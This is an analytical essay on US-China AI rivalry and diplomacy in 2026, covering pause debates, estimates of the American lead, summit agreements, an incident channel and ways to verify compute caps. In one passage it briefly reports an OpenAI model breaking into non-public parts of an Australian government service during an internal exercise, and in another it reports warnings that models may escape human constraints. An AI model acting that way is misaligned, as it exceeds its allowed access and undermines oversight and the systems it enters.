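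*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published at the end of November, turns these ideas into proposals for American law and says much less about China. Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He still wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Amodei also argues that the American advantage is large enough to allow reasonable precautions, and that he backs three bills, including the Chip Security Act.

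About a week later, Amodei said he would support a pause if it included a verifiable global freeze that covered China, according to Betz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*. That is hard to reconcile with his calling a pause undesirable, unless he objects mainly to a pause that China does not join. eWeek's *Anthropic CEO* reported that in January he and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had already been open to slowing down somewhat if Chinese companies agreed.

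Amodei's views on authoritarian states and chips have barely changed since 2024, but he has changed his mind about what to do with a lead and now wants to use part of it for safety.

### Whether China would press on

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent stated the third premise on 8 September 2026. "We can't pause," he said, in remarks quoted by the Center for American Progress. "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause."

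Bessent's claim could mean that China would carry on if the United States stopped alone. This is plausible even if Chinese leaders have no interest in superintelligence, because China would have a chance to catch up and little reason to refuse it. The claim could also mean that China would reject a pause that bound both countries and that each could verify. Only this stronger claim rules out cooperation, and Bessent offered no evidence for it.

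Much of the published evidence concerns whether China is racing to superintelligence now, which is a separate question. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher whom Rendall and colleagues cite, concludes that the story of such a race is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall and colleagues add that some of these people probably believe the story, while others may be deliberately exaggerating the threat. They note that much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which gain from policies that favour racing. They also see little of the secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race. Washington has let Nvidia ship its H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which would be odd in an all-out race.

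Interested parties can promote a narrative that is true, so the evidence from China matters more than who promoted it first. A 2026 report by Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, described growing Chinese research on the safety of frontier models. At the launch of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China set up, Xi Jinping said that countries should "ensure that AI is always under human control". A November 2026 essay in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, went further, warning that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival.

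The *Qiushi* essay is hard to dismiss as diplomacy, because the journal's main readers are party officials. The game-theoretic case for cooperation depends on both governments seeing loss of control as a shared danger, and the essay is some evidence that they do. But the essay is not government policy, and the two governments could mean different dangers by "loss of control." The Center for American Progress cites the researcher Zilan Qian's point that people in China define the term in many different ways.

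There is evidence on the other side too. Chinese companies have talked openly about superintelligence since 2025. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, called it the goal beyond AGI that September, and the company was planning to spend more than $50 billion on AI and cloud infrastructure over three years. Chinese laboratories have also kept releasing powerful models as open weights, which anyone can download and run. A developer can't recall a model once people have downloaded it, which is hard to reconcile with keeping AI always under human control. Some experts read Xi's speech as a hint that Beijing might restrict open models if they caused security problems. The Chinese company Moonshot nonetheless released its Kimi K3 model with open weights in July 2026.

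This evidence is more consistent with China wanting to stay close to the frontier than with it gambling everything on superintelligence. Brookings says Chinese laboratories are short of chips and capital and are looking for cheaper ways to keep up with American ones. A speaker in the podcast *China's Not the Problem. We Are* argues that China is running "a different kind of race" but still wants to keep pace with American models.

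A country in that position might slow down if the leader did, since it would have less to follow, or it might take the lead. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* reports that Anthropic warns that "whoever continues while others pause could inherit the lead", and that companies can hide AI training far more easily than states can hide missile silos. Even a Chinese government that sincerely feared losing control of AI could therefore cheat, or expect the United States to.

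Speeches and spending are not enough to determine how China would respond if the United States proposed a mutual slowdown. The Center for American Progress recommended that American officials ask. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) goes further and wants the United States to pause AI research before negotiating, both to gain time and to show China that it is serious. If China proved determined to race, American companies would resume research as slowly as they could without losing. This plan would test Bessent's claim, but the United States would give up part of its lead.

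### How much safety a lead can buy

Aschenbrenner argued that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver". If AI began to improve itself dangerously fast, the United States could use some of its lead to work on alignment before continuing. He thought a two-year lead was very different from a two-month lead, which he wrote would leave no margin for safety.

The available estimates of the US lead over China are closer to two months than to two years. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* collected several in May 2026, shortly after Anthropic gave a small group of users access to Mythos, a model with unusual hacking abilities. AI researcher Sebastian Raschka published a newer estimate in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026).

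| Who made the estimate | Comparison | Chinese lag |
|---|---|---|
| Hassabis, January 2026 | Chinese and American AI generally | About 6 months |
| Amodei, spring 2026 | Chinese frontier systems and Mythos | 6 to 12 months |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, spring 2026 | DeepSeek V4 and the top American models | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI, spring 2026 | Average across models | About 7 months |
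| Raschka, December 2026 | Best Chinese open-weight model and best public closed models | About 3 months |

The estimates compare different models in different ways, so the fall from seven or eight months to three doesn't show that China halved the gap in half a year. Raschka's figure also leaves out unreleased models. American companies have held back some of their strongest systems, so the gap between the two countries' best laboratories may be longer than three months. Chinese companies may also have unreleased models, and outsiders can't measure those on either side.

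Benchmark scores can also hide differences in ability. In the spring, the top American models solved 79.2% of the problems on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, and the top Chinese models solved 78.8%. On LMArena, where people compare two anonymous answers and choose the better one, the American lead was 27.7 rating points, which means the American model would win about 54% of direct comparisons. On expert-level tasks, the lead was 46.3 points, a win rate of about 57%. The American lead was larger on harder tasks, where it would matter most in a race to superintelligence.

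Computing power is another omission. The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now or never moment* reports that Anthropic cited an analysis in May 2026 that put Huawei's total AI chip capacity at only 4% of Nvidia's that year. A company with more chips can run more copies of its model and do more research. Tarun Chhabra, who had led the American delegation in Geneva before joining Anthropic, told the Senate in December 2025 that access to advanced chips was the most important controllable factor in whether China closed the gap. If he is right, export controls could lengthen the lead and leave more time for safety. But Chinese laboratories have stayed close despite the shortage, which Anthropic attributes to smuggled chips, computing power rented abroad, and distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a better model's outputs.

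These estimates can be compared with the time that safety measures take. Amodei suggests legally requiring companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next generation. Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project modelled such a rule from January 2027, generously assuming that it applied to every improvement in a model. They estimated that it would delay an AI that could fully automate AI research by about 2 months, and one that could do nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months. These are medians from very wide ranges.

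If China continued at full speed and the US lead were three months, the rule would cut the lead to about one month by the time AI could automate its own research, and eliminate it before AI could do most office work. With a seven-month lead, about five months would remain at the earlier point and 2 to 3.5 months at the later one. So the United States may be able to wait this long and stay ahead, but only if Raschka's figure understates its lead. In the same model, the 14-day wait Anthropic has adopted as an experiment would set the company back about two to four weeks if it kept to that wait throughout.

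More ambitious plans would take at least as long as the US lead over China. In September Amodei hoped for an extra year or two to work on alignment. Even one year equals the longest estimate of the lead in the table, and using all of that lead would leave the United States level with China. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would require many years of slower development, and therefore an international agreement.

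This simple subtraction may overstate how much of its lead the US would lose by slowing down. Chinese companies that learn from American models would have less to copy if American companies released fewer of them. Theft of American models, however, would help Chinese companies catch up.

Amodei's rule that democracies should slow down by no more than their lead is also difficult to follow when estimates of that lead range from 3 to 12 months. A government that slowed down by eight months, believing that was its lead, would fall behind without knowing it if the lead were really three months. A government that feared this mistake would probably slow down very little.

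Competition at home is a further problem, because no single company holds the whole American lead over China. Suppose Anthropic were seven months ahead of the best Chinese laboratory but three weeks ahead of OpenAI. If it stopped for two months to work on safety, OpenAI would overtake it long before any Chinese company could. American companies can therefore use the national lead for safety work only if they slow down together, which is why Amodei wants the government to help them coordinate. The government would have to want this too. Rendall and colleagues object that Aschenbrenner assumed the United States would be interested in a safety regime, while the Trump administration has sought AI dominance and shown little concern for alignment. The action plan does call for research on understanding and controlling AI systems, but its main aim is to speed up AI development.

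### Negotiating from strength

Aschenbrenner also expected a lead to help diplomacy. He argued that once it was clear the United States would win, it could offer China a deal, and China would accept because it had no better option. Rendall and colleagues reply that this assumes China would wait quietly until then. The risk of preventive war could be highest at the very moment Aschenbrenner chose for the offer.

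Some people in China doubt that the United States would make such an offer at all. According to Geopolitechs, they believe Washington seeks talks and limits when its technological lead is small and relies on pressure when the lead is overwhelming. On that view, an American proposal to slow down together looks like a way to hold China back just as it is catching up.

The record of AI diplomacy supports this only in part. The Trump administration showed little interest in safety talks for most of its first year or so, and returned to the subject in April 2026, when estimates of the US lead had fallen to months. But Biden's officials sought the Geneva talks in 2024, when Alibaba's chairman thought Chinese companies were possibly two years behind. Both administrations restricted chip sales while they talked about safety.

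Chinese critics of Amodei concentrated on that combination. Stan reported that China's commerce ministry called Amodei's September essay proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony in AI", although Amodei was writing for himself and not for the government. The technology commentator Xiang Ligang complained that Amodei wanted China's cooperation while trying to widen the American lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University noted that Anthropic competes with Chinese open models and so has a commercial interest in restrictions on them.

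Chinese state television had earlier published conditions for talks, including proof from the United States that any rules would bind its own companies. The Center for American Progress responds that American rules already fall harder on American companies. In 2026 Washington forced Anthropic to withdraw its most advanced models for some weeks and had OpenAI limit the release of one of its own, while it exempted Chinese open models from its voluntary system for reviewing new models. This weakens the charge that American concern about safety is only a pretext for holding China back, but it does not address the complaint about chips, which Amodei wants to keep from China even as the two countries coordinate.

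A larger lead would give the United States more to bargain with, but it would also make a deal less necessary. In 2024 Amodei thought adversaries might eventually give up competing in return for a share of AI's benefits. Under his 2026 proposals, China would coordinate on safety while also accepting the export controls, so its main reason to agree would be its own fear of losing control of AI.

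## What talks and verification can deliver

Some people reject both a race and a grand treaty, and think the United States and China can compete over AI while cooperating on a few dangers that threaten both. Sullivan, Brundage and Werner take this view, as do several Chinese scholars. AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* quotes Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University, who in May 2026 called a "sweeping cooperation framework" unrealistic. She would start with exchanges on AI safety testing, AI crisis exercises, an agreed vocabulary, and a way to communicate about incidents. One of her worries is that a government could mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack.

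Her colleague Sun Chenghao proposed building on the Lima sentence about nuclear weapons by bringing in other nuclear powers and working out detailed rules. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University added that exchanges must be mutual, because China would not submit to risk assessments that the United States had designed alone.

### Which topics could survive the rivalry

Jay Kimmel, a former US diplomat and a fellow at the research organisation GovAI, asked 13 experts which topics the US and Chinese governments should discuss, and published the results in the newsletter ChinaTalk in September 2026. Seven were former US officials who had taken part in official talks with China under Obama, Trump or Biden, and six worked on unofficial (Track 2) dialogues about AI safety. Each expert scored twelve topics from 1 to 5, once for feasibility (the chance that government talks would make meaningful progress)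 and once for value in reducing serious risks.

Both groups thought cooperation would be valuable, but they disagreed about whether it could work. The former officials rated only two topics above 50% feasibility: nuclear risk, and using new AI models to find and close security holes in open-source software. The Track 2 group was more hopeful about nearly every topic and considered the topics more urgent.

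Four topics led when Kimmel combined feasibility and value:

- AI that helps people make chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons
- biosecurity controls on models
- dangers from non-state actors, such as terrorists
- nuclear risk

The first three overlap heavily. They concern threats from people whom neither government wants to arm, and experts can discuss them in technical terms.

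The poll is too small to support a precise ranking. If one of the seven former officials had scored a topic 5 instead of 2, the group's average would have risen by more than 0.4 points. Kimmel also found the participants through professional contacts and referrals. The gap between the groups is more informative, because it appeared on almost every topic and has a plausible cause: the former officials had watched such talks fail. For example, China suspended several dialogues after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan in 2022.

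Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, looked for US-China common ground in 30 Chinese and 14 American policy and company documents. They collected the documents in April 2024, read them in the original languages, and sorted 430 passages by the risk or type of regulation discussed. They then graded the overlap between the two countries as strong, moderate or weak.

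Overlap was strong on two risks, unreliable systems and users knowing too little about them, and on using AI to improve safety and consulting companies, experts and the public. It was only moderate on dangerous capabilities, the category that includes the weapons topics at the top of Kimmel's poll. The question in American documents was how much more AI would help someone build a weapon than what they could already find online. One Chinese state-linked institute tested models for hazardous chemicals, but as a type of forbidden content, alongside gambling and pornography. A 2024 Chinese draft standard mentioned AI-made chemical and biological weapons, but a later draft dropped the reference.

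The two studies answer different questions. Governments can use similar language about reliability because little is at stake, while a topic on which their documents differ may be the one most worth discussing. The studies are also not fully independent, since Kimmel took some topics from Siddiqui and colleagues' list. Some of the documents are now out of date. Executive agencies supplied 161 of the 189 American passages, many from a Biden order on AI that Trump has since rescinded. Chinese interest in frontier risks has grown since the documents were written, so Chinese documents may now cover dangerous capabilities more, and American documents less, than the studies found.

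### Three summits in 2026

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026. The Chinese foreign ministry said that at their May meeting in Beijing they had a constructive exchange on AI and agreed to set up a dialogue between their governments. The ministry did not describe the dialogue's scope, but Bessent said he wanted to keep powerful models away from non-state actors and expected talks within four to eight weeks.

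They took about 18 weeks. Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng held the first conversation on AI in New York in September, during a round of trade talks, according to CCTV News' *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*. China's commerce ministry said follow-up work would also go through the trade talks, as Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026) reported. This gives the dialogue senior sponsors but exposes it to disputes over tariffs and chips. When Bessent and He spoke again on 6 November, the Chinese summary in Xinhua's *何立峰与美财长、贸易代表视频通话* (2026) recorded serious concern about new American economic restrictions and did not mention AI.

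The Washington summit on 24 September produced the most definite commitments. A White House fact sheet announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", with another exchange by November, and a communication channel for SI incidents. It also said that both leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" as their name for AI, so it doesn't commit the two governments to discussing superintelligence in the usual sense. Despite this agreement, the Chinese foreign ministry called the forum the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

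The accounts agree that the dialogue would cover risks and benefits and would continue in November. The governments disagree about where it should lead. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote in a post that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", as quoted in Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026). Two days after the fact sheet came out, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said China was willing to continue the dialogue and wanted the United Nations at the centre of AI governance, according to Xinhua's *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026). The same dispute over the UN had come up in Geneva two years earlier.

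On 10 November, Bessent added that he expected the governments to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026). China's public summary listed neither kind of method.

Trump and Xi agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI at Shenzhen on 19 November, as BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported. This was a change for Trump, who in September had been reluctant to add guardrails in case the United States lost its lead. But neither government published a list of the guardrails, and the United States had tightened its limits on AI chip exports to China just before the meeting. Trump also rejected global regulation of AI, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as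 Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

The Chinese summary in Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) has one sentence on AI, in which Xi said the countries should communicate and coordinate to guard against safety risks and keep AI under human control. It does not mention guardrails, the dialogue, the incident channel or military AI.

Military AI came up the next day, when Bessent described a further agreement on television. Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes two versions from the same interview, one in which humans would be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes and another in which no "major military operation" would begin without a human. The first would cover a drone choosing a target or software routing supplies, while the second might cover only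 the order to start an attack. Neither government has put either version in a written statement or explained how it would work, as Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. An officer or diplomat trying to hold the other side to the Shenzhen agreement would therefore have no text to cite. The promise made in Lima was narrower, but both governments published it in nearly the same words.

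There is no public sign that the November session of the dialogue took place. On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described it as due that month, and neither government had announced it by early December. Officials may have counted their conversations in Shenzhen as the session, or met privately.

The incident channel is also hard to assess. Two days before the Shenzhen summit, EconoTimes could find no public information on who would staff it, what would count as an incident, or what either government should do after an alert. OpenAI had disclosed that one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service during an internal exercise in June. It is unclear, for example, whether Washington should have alerted Beijing to this if the channel had existed then. The victim was in a third country, but a Chinese official might reasonably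 want to know that an American model was breaking into government systems.

A hotline also helps only if someone answers it. Kimmel recalls that during the spy balloon crisis of 2023, the US defense secretary tried to reach his Chinese counterpart on a line built for such emergencies, and the Chinese military did not connect the call. Calls on an AI channel could also go unanswered unless the two governments had agreed beforehand on who answers and how quickly. Regular tests would show whether those arrangements worked.

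### The objection to signing anything

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, advised the United States to talk to China about AI but sign nothing. Its reasons were that the delegations lacked technical experts and that AI has no countable unit like the tonnage of warships, which the naval treaties of the 1920s limited. Without such a unit, one side could break an agreement without the other noticing.

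Kimmel's example of a 2015 agreement between the United States and China supports the objection. The two countries promised not to steal trade secrets by hacking "with the intent of" helping their own companies. Neither trusted the other to judge intent, and the agreement soon failed. "Minimum guardrails" would be even harder to enforce.

Talks have some value even without a signed agreement. Former American officials told Chow (*Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, 2026) that safety talks give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. But talks can also replace action. Kimmel concedes that both governments may want to look responsible, or to have another item for a summit announcement, without changing anything.

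The shortage of experts is the easier problem to solve. Kimmel suggests that Washington ask AI companies, academics and safety organisations for public comments before the talks, as it did when it set up a trade board with China. The lack of a unit for measuring AI, as tonnage measured warships, is harder to solve, although tonnage was not always reliable. Germany declared its battleship *Bismarck* at 35,000 tons when it displaced more than 41,000. Computing power could serve as that unit for AI, since chips are physical objects and engineers can count the calculations used to train a model.

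A unit is useful only if a rival can check the numbers. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that checking is the main obstacle to arms control. A state must reveal enough to prove that it is keeping an agreement, but whatever it reveals may also help its rival attack it. An agreement is possible only if the inspected state can safely reveal enough to satisfy the inspecting state. They find that this trade-off undermined arms control in Iraq after the Gulf War, among the great powers between the world wars, and during the Cold War.

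Limits on AI are harder to verify than limits on nuclear missiles. The United States and the Soviet Union could count each other's silos by satellite without entering a base or learning how the missiles worked, and their 1972 agreement limited launchers, which satellites could see. From above, a data centre training a dangerous model looks much like one running a shopping website. An inspector who went inside might learn a company's best algorithms or see military work on the same machines. A full list of data centres would help a rival that wanted to sabotage or bomb them.

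### How to check a cap on training runs

Suppose the two governments agreed to cap the training of any model at 10²⁶ calculations, the level at which Biden's order had required American companies to report it. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, can perform about 10¹⁵ calculations a second at its peak and perhaps 40% of that in practice. Reaching the cap would therefore take about 2.9 million chip-days, which is 29 days with 100,000 chips or almost eight years with 1,000. Anyone who wanted to exceed the cap quickly would need a very large cluster, which would draw more than 100 megawatts of electricity.

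Two papers describe how one country might catch another breaking an AI agreement. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024) is by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, sets out six layers of verification. One layer uses security features built into AI chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to the chips, and three rely on people, for instance through whistleblower programmes.

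Verification would start with finding the data centres, through satellite images, power use and records of chip sales. Inspectors would then need to learn what the chips are doing. In a large training run, thousands of chips exchange data constantly and in a regular pattern, so a device that records network traffic or power use could help to distinguish training from other work, such as answering customers' questions. A developer could also keep a log of its training, and inspectors could repeat randomly chosen parts to see whether they got the same results.

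| Check | Is it available? | Does it need inspectors? | What could it miss? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and power use | Yes | No | What the chips are doing, and small sites |
| Chip sales records | In part | Yes, to confirm the count | Smuggled or secretly made chips |
| Security features in chips | In part, but unproven against a hostile state | Yes, to look for tampering | Chips nobody has declared |
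| Devices attached to chips | Not ready for use between rival states | Yes, to install and guard them | Chips nobody has declared |
| Repeating parts of a training run | Early methods | Yes, or a site both states trust | Runs nobody has declared |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Yes, in principle | Interviews need access to staff | Secrets kept by loyal or frightened staff |

Today's checks can show that a large data centre exists, but not whether it has broken the cap. Scher and Thiergart argue that access can often replace missing technology. For example, inspectors can visit the building if no trusted monitoring device exists. That makes a cap possible sooner, but it brings back the problem Coe and Vaynman identified, because inspectors may see far more than they need to. A well-designed device would be better because it could report only whether a training run had passed the cap, but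 China and the United States would both have to trust it. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected backdoors in its H20 chips, so Beijing is unlikely to accept a monitoring feature in an American chip without taking the chip apart.

Baker and colleagues describe their six layers as largely independent, so one may catch a violation that another misses. Suppose, for illustration, that each layer had a 50% chance of detecting a violation. If all six were fully independent, a violation would escape them all one time in 64. But a government that built a secret data centre would evade the chip features and both types of device at once, leaving three layers, and the violation would escape one time in eight. Finding undeclared chips therefore matters as much as monitoring declared ones, and it is getting harder as China makes more of its own chips, which don't appear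 in American sales records.

The cap also weakens over time even if everyone obeys it. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that better methods halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁶ calculations today would need an eighth as many in two years. The full range implies a 3- to 28-fold reduction over the same period. The estimate predates AI systems doing much of the research themselves, which could speed up progress.

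The governments could lower the cap every year to keep up. But each reduction would cover more ordinary commercial models and require inspections at more sites, which would cost companies more and reveal more to the rival. Cheating would also become easier. After an eightfold improvement, 1,000 chips could train the forbidden model in about a year instead of eight, while drawing little more than one megawatt. Baker and colleagues designed their system for larger projects that use thousands of high-end chips.

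A rule could instead limit what a model can do, such as help make a biological weapon, regardless of how much computing power went into it. Better algorithms wouldn't undermine such a rule. But inspectors would need to test the model itself, and the two governments would first have to agree on the tests. Bessent had hoped to begin exchanging testing methods in November.
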